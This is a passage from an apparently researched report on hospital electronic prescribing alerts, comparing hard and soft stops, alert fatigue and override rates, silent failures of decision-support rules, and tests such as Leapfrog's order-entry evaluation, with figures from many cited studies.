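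If a hospital changes only how strict a block is, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Requiring a senior doctor's signature to override the block reduces missed cases but increases wrong blocks. Reducing both requires giving the rule better information. For instance, software that could read a diagnosis of HIV and a low immune cell count from the record could automatically allow many of the justified orders.

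### Asking for a reason instead

A gentler approach is a soft stop that asks for a reason. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tried this at almost the same time, in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The drugs were warfarin and NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and also raises the risk of bleeding. They assigned 1,963 clinicians to either an ordinary warning or a customized alert that, according to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, asked for a "reason for override".

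Asking for a reason had no measurable benefit. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the 464 customized alerts and 28% of the 560 ordinary ones. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), so it could have modestly lowered those odds or markedly raised them.

Doctors with a weak reason for an order have more incentive to drop it if they must make a phone call, which can take several minutes, than if they must type a reason, which takes seconds. But the two trials don't establish that doctors respond to blocks and ignore questions, because the trials involved different drugs and control groups, and the doctors may have started with different habits. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, a Swedish register study, found that patients on warfarin had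 only about a fifth of the usual odds of getting an NSAID instead of codeine, a painkiller that is safer with warfarin. Doctors showed no such caution about sulfamethoxazole. If Philadelphia's doctors were similar, those who still ordered an NSAID had often already considered the risk, and the alert gave them no new reason to change their minds.

### Where blocking has worked

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. As Bresnick reports in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies of how hospitals delivered care found an improvement in the measure they targeted, and so did half of the studies of patients' health. The improvements included fewer blood clots in injured patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them.

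None of those comparisons counted adverse events, so the review is stronger evidence that blocks change behavior than that they are safe. It also found workarounds. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, they avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Such a rule can look successful in the hospital's statistics while making the record less accurate. Staff accepted hard stops more readily where the hospital had involved them in the design and revised it quickly after complaints, and probably also where the blocks were rare.

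Much of the newer evidence concerns a laboratory test for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes serious diarrhea but that many people carry without being ill. If a hospital gives a carrier a laxative and then tests the resulting diarrhea, the test can come back positive, and the patient may get antibiotics for an infection they don't have. Several hospitals therefore block the test for patients who have had a laxative in the past 48 hours.

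*Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compared soft-stop and hard-stop versions of this rule at one New York hospital. The soft stop did not change the hospital's reported infection rate, even though a physician contacted those who ignored it. The rate fell after the hospital replaced it with a hard stop, which blocked the test. But American hospitals, which face financial penalties for high rates, report every new positive test, so blocking tests can lower the reported rate even if just as many patients are ill. The compliance measure in Philadelphia had a similar weakness.

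*Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital* is a reason for caution about the size of the benefit. At the two hospitals it studied, staff had to approve every test before the laboratory ran it. The share of tests that didn't meet the criteria fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, but infections fell by only 13%, which could easily be due to chance.

The best way to check a block is to follow the patients whose orders it stops. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023) did this at the University of North Carolina's hospital in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*. Over about six months, doctors placed 85 orders that broke the testing guideline. Specialists in antibiotic use reviewed 53 of these, approved 33 and refused 20. The refusals look right, though the sample is small. None of the 20 patients later received antibiotics for the infection, and the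 only one who later needed a test during the same stay tested negative.

The other 32 orders bypassed the specialists, with approval from someone else or from nobody. A senior doctor emailed 18 of the people responsible to ask why. Three had not known about the review, and two said that their patients had refused the laxative but nobody had recorded the refusal. By their account, the block was wrong, because the rule applied to a laxative that the patients never took. Orders that bypassed the specialists fell from 53% of the nonstandard orders in the first month to 33% in the sixth.

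### Designing the way through

North Carolina's specialists approved most of the requests they received, so the hospital needed a working way to grant exceptions. The block may still have been useful, because doctors with weak cases may not have asked. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar block at five Michigan hospitals, which an infection specialist could lift after discussing the case. Of the 248 tests the hospitals ran this way, 26 were positive, and all 26 patients received treatment. The researchers found no reports of harm from delayed tests, but they didn't know how many orders the block had stopped.

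A doctor there could also stop the laxative, wait 48 hours and order the test if the diarrhea continued. This suits most patients, but some people with liver disease cannot safely stop their laxatives, so they can get the test only through the specialist.

A block that doctors can override only by asking someone also requires that person to be available. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) report on a block at UMass Memorial Medical Center that operated only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. The alert linked to a chat group where infection specialists answered requests, so doctors did not have to find a phone number and remember to call. Over about a year, the block appeared 432 times and the hospital ran 79 tests, of which 20 were positive. Turning the block off at night and on weekends lets some unnecessary tests through, but this does little harm when the order is for a test, and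 no patient has to wait until Monday for permission.

These hospitals could reasonably block orders because a patient can usually wait a day for the test. The Philadelphia alert applied the same technique to treatments, some of them urgent. A block is easier to justify for treatments when the exception is rare and the record can confirm it, as with methotrexate. Patients with arthritis take it once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them, but some cancer patients do need it daily. ISMP recommends a weekly default and a hard stop on daily oral orders until someone has verified a suitable cancer diagnosis. This requirement separates the two groups almost perfectly, and a doctor treating leukemia can meet it immediately.

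Based on his trial, Strom told Reuters Health that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where no alternative exists. His example was a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The bleeding risk from combining warfarin with the antibiotic builds up slowly, so the software could instead release the first dose immediately and require a pharmacist to review the combination within a day. The patient would then get the drug even if the doctor was distracted, and the review would come before most of the danger. The control group received a similar safeguard, a phone call, which changed few orders in the first ten minutes. Counting the orders changed by the next morning would be a better test of the call.

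## Warnings that clinicians override

Hospitals block only a few kinds of order. For most risks they use soft stops, which are warnings that clinicians can dismiss and usually do. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023. Override rates like this are mostly due to bad advice rather than clinicians ignoring good advice. Dangerous orders are rare, and the people who write the rules try hard not to miss any, so most warnings appear on orders that are safe.

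### The arithmetic of a broad rule

Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders, of which 5 are dangerous. A rule flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones.

> real warnings = 5 × 90% = 4.5
>
> false alarms = 995 × 10% = 99.5

The doctors see about 104 warnings, of which 4 or 5 matter. Safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, so even with a small error rate on safe orders, the rule produces far more false warnings than correct ones. The table compares this rule with a broader and a narrower one.

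| Rule | Real warnings | False alarms | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 10% of safe orders | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| Catches 100%, flags 20% of safe orders | 5 | 199 | 2% |
| Catches 60%, flags 1% of safe orders | 3 | 10 | 23% |

A rule that detects more dangerous orders can protect fewer patients if doctors stop reading its warnings. Suppose, using invented percentages, that doctors act on 5% of the real warnings from the second, broader rule because they have stopped reading them, and on half of those from the third, narrower rule. The second rule then stops 0.25 dangerous orders per 1,000, and the third stops 1.5. A committee that worries only about missed cases will still choose the second rule, which would be the right choice if doctors heeded every warning.

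Real dose rules can be about as broad as the first one. One children's hospital ran all of its vendor's default dose rules but had the computer log the warnings without showing them to anyone. The rules fired on 12% of 834,911 orders, or about 100,000 times. Another children's hospital found 539 true overdoses among 55,546 antibiotic orders, just under 1%. If overdoses were equally common at the first hospital, no more than about one in twelve of its warnings could have been for a true overdose.

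In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) checked how many alerts mattered at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The hospital had already switched off 12 of its software's 19 kinds of check, but the software still produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists reviewed the 609 that the software rated severe and 38 about duplicate prescriptions, and judged 105 to be correct and relevant to the patient. These were 16% of the reviewed alerts and 5.8% of all alerts. The share of all alerts that mattered is probably between those two figures, since some of the milder, unreviewed alerts may have mattered too.

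Most of the alerts that the pharmacists rejected were medically correct. For example, candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs for the heart and blood pressure, can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the pharmacists considered that warning irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. A rule that checks only the drug list cannot make this distinction. The broad rules also missed many problems. The pharmacists made 158 interventions without a prompt from the software, compared with 86 that it prompted.

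### When clinicians stop reading

Clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss all warnings without reading them. This is called alert fatigue, and approval prompts for AI agents could produce the same habit. In the Alabama data, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest, which suggests that alert fatigue was common there. Doctors told Masud and colleagues that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it.

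Clinicians also spend little time on each alert. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a health system where pop-up alerts for hospital inpatients appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is an average of roughly five seconds per alert, which is rarely enough time to reconsider a prescription.

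At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, doctors corrected the order after only 4–10% of dose alerts, and less often when the overdose was larger. In *Analysis Of Electronic Medication Orders With Large Overdoses*, Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues (2014) examined 5.4 million orders and traced the most extreme overdoses to eight causes, all of which could be addressed by changing the system. Doctors may have ignored alerts about the largest overdoses because many were obviously artifacts of how the system recorded the dose. But a real overdose could look the same on the screen. The boy at UCSF took more than 38 times the right dose after several people had dismissed an overdose alert.

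Hospitals with more alerts per order tend to have higher override rates. The table compares sites from three studies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers a Seoul emergency department. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals and its application* describes a deliberately short list of rules used in 49 Chinese inpatient departments.

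| Place | Alerts per 100 drug orders | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Two Saudi hospitals, 2015–2017 | 87 | 95.2% |
| Seoul emergency department, 2016–2017 | 14 | 63.8% |
| Chinese inpatient departments, 2013–2015 | 0.7 | 15.0% |

This pattern fits alert fatigue, but it would also appear if short lists contained better rules. The table does not show how many dangerous orders each system missed, and a short list probably misses more.

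The rates are also hard to compare because hospitals define an override differently. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) returned to the Seoul emergency department and read the charts behind 382 alerts. According to the computer's log, doctors had overridden 200 of them and changed the order after the other 182. But many of those doctors had placed the same order again within 48 hours. When the researchers counted these as overrides, the total rose to at least 355. They had chosen alerts that doctors often overrode, so their rate of 92.9% does not apply to the whole department, but the 63.8% in the table is probably too low. The Chinese figure also comes from a log and could be too low for the same reason.

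### Justified and mistaken overrides

Judging whether clinicians were right to override alerts requires examining individual cases, not just the override rate. *Computerized physician order entry needs further refinement to substantially reduce medication errors*, from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, summarizes an early attempt to do this by Saul Weingart and colleagues at five primary-care practices. Doctors there overrode 91% of drug allergy alerts and 89% of alerts about severe drug interactions. Two physicians who reviewed a random sample of 189 alerts agreed with 98% of the overrides and judged more than a third of the alerts invalid, often because the patient no longer took the drug in question. Doctors were nearly 18 times more likely to override an alert when renewing a prescription, which makes sense if the patient has already taken the drugs together without trouble.

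Three patients in the sample were injured after a doctor overrode an alert and none after a doctor heeded one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three injuries came from 122 overrides, or about 2.5%. That is a low risk for one prescription, but the practices overrode about nine in ten of the 3,481 alerts they received. If the same rate held for all those overrides, roughly 75 patients would have been injured. Three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and heeding the alert might not have prevented every injury, but the low count in a small sample does not show that overrides were harmless.

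At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. In Seoul, Park and colleagues judged only 7.3% of the alerts relevant to the patient and 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing a case, so these figures depend a good deal on who is judging.

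The Brigham's intensive care units provide the best evidence that the distinction between appropriate and inappropriate overrides matters. Two pharmacists there judged 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017 against criteria set in advance, and found 81.6% appropriate. Patients who received the drug had 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. But only four of the 56 injuries were definite, and most of the others were changes on a heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier tracing when they judged an override, so a patient whose tracing was already abnormal was more likely both to have the override marked inappropriate and to be counted as injured. This probably exaggerates the sixfold difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

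The same units also show why a low override rate can be misleading. Doctors there heeded more than 97% of the alerts about drugs that are risky for older people. Of the 21 overrides the pharmacists reviewed, 18 were inappropriate. These alerts were usually right, which seems to be why doctors trusted them and why the few overrides were usually wrong. Doctors dismissed the other kinds of alert more than 80% of the time. Most of those overrides were justified, but a mistaken one was much harder to notice.

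### Why weak warnings stay

In 2015 the Brigham replaced the software it had written with a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Staff had adjusted the old rules over the years to remove irrelevant warnings, and the hospital lost that work in the move. The old system had no active alerts about giving potassium or magnesium to patients with weak kidneys. In the new system, these mostly insignificant alerts accounted for half of the kidney-related overrides that the pharmacists reviewed.

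Khan and Schnipper later interviewed 22 people at the Brigham, including doctors who received alerts and committee members who approved them. They write that vendors want a complete inventory of alerts so that nobody can fault them for leaving something out. Hospital safety leaders have a similar incentive. One committee member said that without a pop-up someone would miss the problem, and the hospital would have a safety event or a citation from The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. If a patient is harmed and no alert existed, people can blame the committee. Adding an alert can protect the committee even if nobody reads it, because people can then blame the doctor who dismissed it.

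Adding an alert is also cheaper than fixing the underlying problem. One interviewee said that hiring pharmacy technicians would help complete medication lists at admission, but the hospital used a pop-up to tell doctors to do it. Khan and Schnipper cite a study in which a new drug alert cost $252 to $518 to create, plus 10–20% of that each year to maintain. These figures exclude the time people spend closing the alert.

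Removing an alert takes more effort, and it was nobody's main job at the Brigham. The information systems team met monthly to review alerts that clinicians accepted 1% of the time or less. It took some of them back to the committees that had approved them, which were often reluctant to give them up. The hospital retired zero to two alerts a month out of thousands, and even at two a month, removing one thousand would take more than 40 years.

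Doctors also judged an alert by whether it improved a patient's care, while administrators mostly asked whether it fired as designed. By the administrators' standard, an alert that correctly detects an irrelevant condition is a success. The interviews cover one hospital, and about 95% of the people contacted did not reply, so those who did may hold stronger views than average. The retirement figures depend less on opinion.

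### Ranking warnings by severity

A hospital can keep a broad set of rules and interrupt clinicians only for the most serious ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three alert levels at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. In 2024 the hospital's rules flagged 123,914 prescriptions.

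| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The levels covered different problems, so the table does not prove that a stricter alert would have the same effect on any given prescription. The researchers also counted stopped prescriptions rather than benefits to patients. But the reminders had almost no effect and made up 42% of the alerts, so the hospital could probably have removed most of them with little loss.

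Better rules can produce more warnings. In April 2024 the Shanghai pharmacists revised the dose rule for a nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. The old rule had flagged two to four prescriptions a month, and the new one flagged 3,022 in May. If the new dose limit was right, the old rule had missed thousands of cases. Doctors dropped about 85% of the spray prescriptions flagged that year. The share of all flagged prescriptions that they dropped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December.

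A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, notes that only single-site studies have shown that alert severity levels and software that learns which alerts to suppress are feasible.

### Running a rule silently first

Before showing anyone a new alert, a hospital can run the rule on live orders and store the results. Staff then count how often the alert would have fired, read a sample of the charts, and adjust the rule. Khan and Schnipper report that the Brigham usually does this for a few weeks, sometimes for a month.

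*Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes a silent run of an alert that a team was developing for risky prescriptions of opioids or benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives. One trigger, meant to catch early refills, fired when a patient still had more than 30% of the last prescription left. It fired on about 17% of prescriptions. Many of these patients were getting a refill at a regular appointment, so the team changed the threshold. The children's hospital that counted 539 antibiotic overdoses also used its results to adjust its dose limits.

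Pilot tests can also reveal errors in the data that a rule uses. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, a September 2026 paper, reviewers judged 87.4% of 667 pilot alerts technically correct. The others exposed outdated laboratory results and wrongly calculated treatment lengths. The developers revised nine rules and added six.

A silent run cannot show how clinicians will respond to the alert. Its log also records only the warnings, so it leaves out orders that the rule should have flagged but didn't. Finding them requires checking a sample of the orders that the rule let through.

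### Removing rules that are already running

The allergy alerts in Alabama look like good candidates for removal. Only 9.7% of them involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest involved related drugs, such as the diuretic furosemide for a patient allergic to Bactrim, the antibiotic in the Philadelphia trial. In 70% of all the alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. Masud and colleagues therefore suggest that the hospital might safely suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts.

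The 52% figure is safer to use because it covers only patients who received the drug after the allergy was on record. The 70% also includes patients who took the drug only before anyone recorded the allergy, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even for the 52%, a record that a nurse gave the drug does not show that the patient tolerated it, so the software would also need data on what happened next.

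A few rules often account for many of the overrides. In the Chinese departments with the short list, one rule about how to dilute esomeprazole, a stomach drug, produced 1,239 of the 2,803 overrides. Doctors overrode its warnings 98% of the time. Without this rule, the departments' override rate would have been 9% instead of 15%.

Hospitals can find such rules by sorting their alerts by override rate, as *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) recommends. Some of the most overridden alerts will have a coding fault, and others a poorly chosen condition. One alert in that paper prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis such as depression, regardless of why the patient had been admitted. A better condition could limit the alert to patients who need the assessment.

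Hospitals should use override rates to choose which alerts to review, but they should not delete an alert only because doctors often override it. Of the 382 alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed in Seoul, 28 were relevant to the patient, and doctors wrongly ignored 15 of those. All 28 were for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so deleting every alert for those drugs would have removed all 28.

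## Rules that silently fail, and the tests that look for them

Clinicians rarely notice when a warning stops appearing, though they complain when one appears too often. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, the outpatient record system was supposed to remind doctors to order a yearly thyroid blood test for patients taking amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive. For more than three years, the reminder did not work for new patients.

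Wright, Hickman and colleagues found the fault by chance, as they explain in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the system and chose the thyroid reminder as an example. The reminder failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year and had never had the thyroid test.

### How a new drug code disabled a reminder

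In outline, the rule was:

> IF the patient is taking drug 40 AND has taken it for at least a year AND has had no thyroid test in the past year, THEN suggest one.

The number 40 was the system's internal code for amiodarone. In November 2009 someone changed the code to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their doctors still got reminders. Patients who started later had code 7099, which the rule did not include.

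For the first year this made no difference, because the rule applied only to patients who had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly. Suppose a clinic always has 500 patients on amiodarone, and each year 100 long-standing patients stop taking it and 100 new ones start.

| Time since the code changed | Patients on the drug for a year or more | Of these, patients the rule still covers |
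|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 400 | 400 |
| 2 years | 400 | 300 |
| 3 years | 400 | 200 |

At no point does the number of reminders drop suddenly, and any one doctor still sees some of them.

Wright and colleagues estimated from the periods before and after the fault that the reminder should have appeared 33,293 times. It appeared 23,519 times, so 9,774 reminders (29%) were missing. Fewer patients were affected, because the reminder can appear repeatedly for one patient and some doctors would have ordered the test anyway. Still, the test often finds a thyroid disorder. In *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, more than a quarter of the patients who started long-term amiodarone and had follow-up tests developed one within 18 months.

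This was a specification failure, because the software correctly applied a rule about drug 40 while the hospital wanted a rule about amiodarone. The two rules were equivalent until 2009. Someone who reread the rule in 2012 would have found it unchanged, so only a person who also knew about the new code could have seen the error. Once the team understood the problem, they fixed it in a day.

### Three more faults at the Brigham

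The discovery prompted the team to graph how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared over five years. The paper describes four faults in all.

| Reminder | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | new drug code | over 3 years | 9,774 missing | a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing | the graphs |
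| Reminders throughout the system | software upgrade | a few days | 859,182 extra | complaints from users |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart disease | failure of a separate drug database | 19 days | 69,592 extra | complaints from users |

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Someone added two conditions to the reminder rule for two-year-olds, one about the child's sex and one about whether the child smoked, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated the unfinished conditions as false, so the reminder never appeared. The person may have meant to edit a different rule, in which case the tests at the time would have covered that rule and found nothing wrong.

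It was surprisingly hard to work out what had happened. Staff were supposed to record every change by hand in a separate database, but its last entry for this rule was from 2006. The system also kept an automatic log, but that was faulty too. The researchers had to restore backup tapes from before and during the failure and compare the two versions of the rule.

In one software upgrade, programmers tidied up some code and expected no visible effect. The system then advised doctors to order a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. This was a software bug, not a specification failure, because the system had stopped applying its rules correctly.

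The antiplatelet reminder was meant for heart patients who were not taking an antiplatelet drug. After a server restarted, the drug database began returning no drugs for the antiplatelet group, so patients already on aspirin appeared untreated. Users complained almost immediately, but finding and fixing the cause took several weeks.

A rule that warns when a drug is absent will fire for everyone if its drug list is empty, and users will complain. With the same fault, a rule that warns when a drug is present will never fire, and users probably won't complain. At the Brigham, both faults that produced extra alerts were discovered quickly, while both that suppressed alerts lasted for years.

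Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organization had had at least one such malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed a software upgrade for at least one malfunction, and 18 blamed changed codes or data fields. The respondents came from a mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with nine who had found any through routine testing. Since users mainly report extra alerts, these organizations probably had silent failures that nobody had found. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across different organizations and record systems.

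### Lists that include eye drops

Most drug rules refer to a list instead of a single code. This saves work because a hospital can write one rule for all beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs, and add new products to the list as they appear. Many hospitals build these lists from active ingredients, which causes trouble when the same ingredient comes in forms that act differently. A capsule or an intravenous drug reaches the whole body through the blood, while an eye drop or a skin cream mostly stays where the patient puts it.

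*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions of this kind at several American organizations. One concerned an alert for smokers who were not taking anything to help them quit. The list of such treatments included varenicline, which at first came only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added it to the list. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray, because the system counted them as already being treated for smoking. One of the researchers saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and thought to check the list.

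At more than one organization, a similar error affected alerts that suggested beta-blockers for heart patients. The alerts did not appear for patients who used timolol, a beta-blocker given as eye drops for glaucoma. Other errors produced unnecessary warnings. One alert recommended checking blood levels of cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system in transplant patients, when the patient was only using cyclosporine eye drops. Doctors who overrode it left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

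Of the nine malfunctions, three suppressed alerts that clinicians needed, four produced unnecessary alerts, and two put the wrong people on lists, one for a clinical trial and the other for early COVID-19 vaccination. User comments exposed three of the four malfunctions that produced unnecessary alerts but none of the three that suppressed alerts, since clinicians cannot comment on an alert that never appears.

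The obvious remedy is to limit each list to forms that reach the bloodstream, even if a drug has no other form yet. Rules that consider the route can also fail, though, because whether it matters depends on the drug. One organization set its duplicate-drug alert to ignore pairs given by different routes, for every drug. This makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but a blood thinner injection and a blood thinner tablet together can cause serious bleeding, and the alert did not appear for patients on both.

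The route often stands in for what the hospital wants to know, such as why the patient takes the drug. Few systems record that in a form rules can use, so somebody has to maintain the lists. Wright and colleagues recommend searching for lists that contain both kinds of product, since these lists are frequently wrong, and having the software notify staff whenever an existing drug gets a new route. New products can enter a hospital's drug database every day or week, so checking each one by hand is unrealistic. *Some unintended consequences of clinical decision support systems* (2007) analyzed 47 examples and had already identified the difficulty of keeping rules current as a common theme.

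### Ranking alerts at the Mayo Clinic

A large hospital system has too many alerts to investigate one by one. The Mayo Clinic's hospitals recorded about 51 million alert events in the first half of 2023, from roughly 3,125 different alerts. Fewer than 8% of the events interrupted anyone. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a small team screened the roughly 1,500 alerts that did interrupt people, excluding those about drug interactions and allergies.

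The team first ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them and found that 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. It then graphed those 11 over time. Eight were steady and three had risen sharply. A standing panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff reviewed the graphs and could explain most of the problems in a single session. For example, one alert told doctors to verify a patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part. It appeared about 303,000 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time.

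The panel didn't recognize one of the rising alerts, so the team interviewed the people who had built it and the people who received it. The alert appeared when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. It rose sharply in April 2023 and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. But Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 around that time. At the site with most of the overrides, bedside nurses also thought monitoring isolation was the infection control staff's job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

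Like the amiodarone rule, this alert began to malfunction although nobody had edited it. The code change at the Brigham was recorded in a computer, so software could search for rules that used the old code. Finding every rule that depends on a masking policy is harder, so someone who knows the policy has to be responsible for the alert. Mayo found many alerts had no clear owner among the clinicians.

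Mayo's method works well for reducing interruptions and alert fatigue but poorly for finding silent failures. An alert that never appears has no overrides, so it falls to the bottom of the ranking. The team also looked for sharp changes in either direction, which could reveal the sudden failure of a common alert but not a gradual decline like the amiodarone reminder's.

### Orders for patients who do not exist

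A more direct way to find a missing warning is to enter an order that should produce one. The Leapfrog Group, the employers' coalition that promoted order entry in the early 2000s, has hospitals do this in a test designed by researchers at the Brigham and the University of Utah. The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) describe the procedure for adult hospitals:

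1. The hospital downloads 9 to 13 invented patients and enters their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results into its live system or an exact copy. It has three hours for this.
2. It then downloads a set of drug orders. A clinician who regularly prescribes at the hospital enters each one, writes down any advice that appears, and cancels the order.
3. The hospital submits the results within another three hours and immediately gets a score, the percentage of dangerous orders that produced a correct warning.

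Warnings that go only to a pharmacist do not count. The test also includes some safe orders, and a hospital that reports warnings on too many of them gets no score. It must then wait 120 days to try again.

In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) analyzed ten years of test results from 2,314 hospitals. They write that almost all the dangerous orders in the tests came from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. Basic checks compare an order with the patient's allergies and other drugs, or with a limit on a single dose. Advanced checks also use information such as diagnoses, age and laboratory results.

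| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Allergies (a basic check) | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Diagnoses (an advanced check) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

In 2018, a typical hospital's software gave no warning for about a third of the test's dangerous orders, and for two thirds of those that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. The trend is hard to interpret because the number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018. The test is also voluntary, and Classen and colleagues suspect that hospitals that skip it are less interested in safety and would do worse.

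The choice of software vendor explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Each of the nine leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score. Much of the difference therefore seems to depend on how a hospital sets up and maintains its system. This supports the view from the Pennsylvania dispute that a hospital can put bad rules into working software.

The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met the group's order-entry standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. According to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the standard if its staff enter at least 85% of drug orders by computer and the system warns about at least 60% of the dangerous test orders, so a hospital can pass even if its software misses 40% of those test orders.

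The standard was lower in 2015. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE systems prevent some medication errors, but miss nearly 40%* reports that a hospital then had to catch only half of the errors, and about 64% of hospitals fully met the standard. That year, the systems missed 13% of the orders that could have killed a patient.

### Re-entering orders from error reports

Schiff, Amato and colleagues (2015), in *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors*, built a harder test from a national collection of medication error reports. Staff who submitted the reports had marked 63,040 of them as related to order entry. Pharmacists read 10,060 of these and helped choose 21 test orders, 18 of them wrong and three correct but complicated. Doctors with at least a year's experience of their own system then tried to enter the orders for test patients, using 13 systems at 16 sites. They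 knew which orders were wrong, but the researchers told them to go ahead as they normally would.

| What happened to the wrong orders | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with no warning or extra step | 100 | 28.0% |
| Accepted with no warning after a small workaround | 101 | 28.3% |
| Accepted after a warning that was easy to ignore or dismiss | 69 | 19.3% |
| Accepted after considerable effort | 28 | 7.8% |
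| Impossible to place | 59 | 16.5% |

In the paper's main result, doctors could place 79.5% of the wrong orders, but this counts 18 orders that they could not test. Without those, the figure is 83.5%. In three quarters of attempts, the system accepted 60 milliliters of insulin in place of 60 units, which is 100 times too much at the usual strength of 100 units per milliliter. In more than a third of attempts, the system gave no specific warning about a thousandfold overdose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone.

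These results show what the software allowed, not how often doctors make such mistakes or how often a pharmacist would catch them. The researchers also chose orders known to cause trouble and sites willing to take part, so the 83.5% figure does not describe errors in general.

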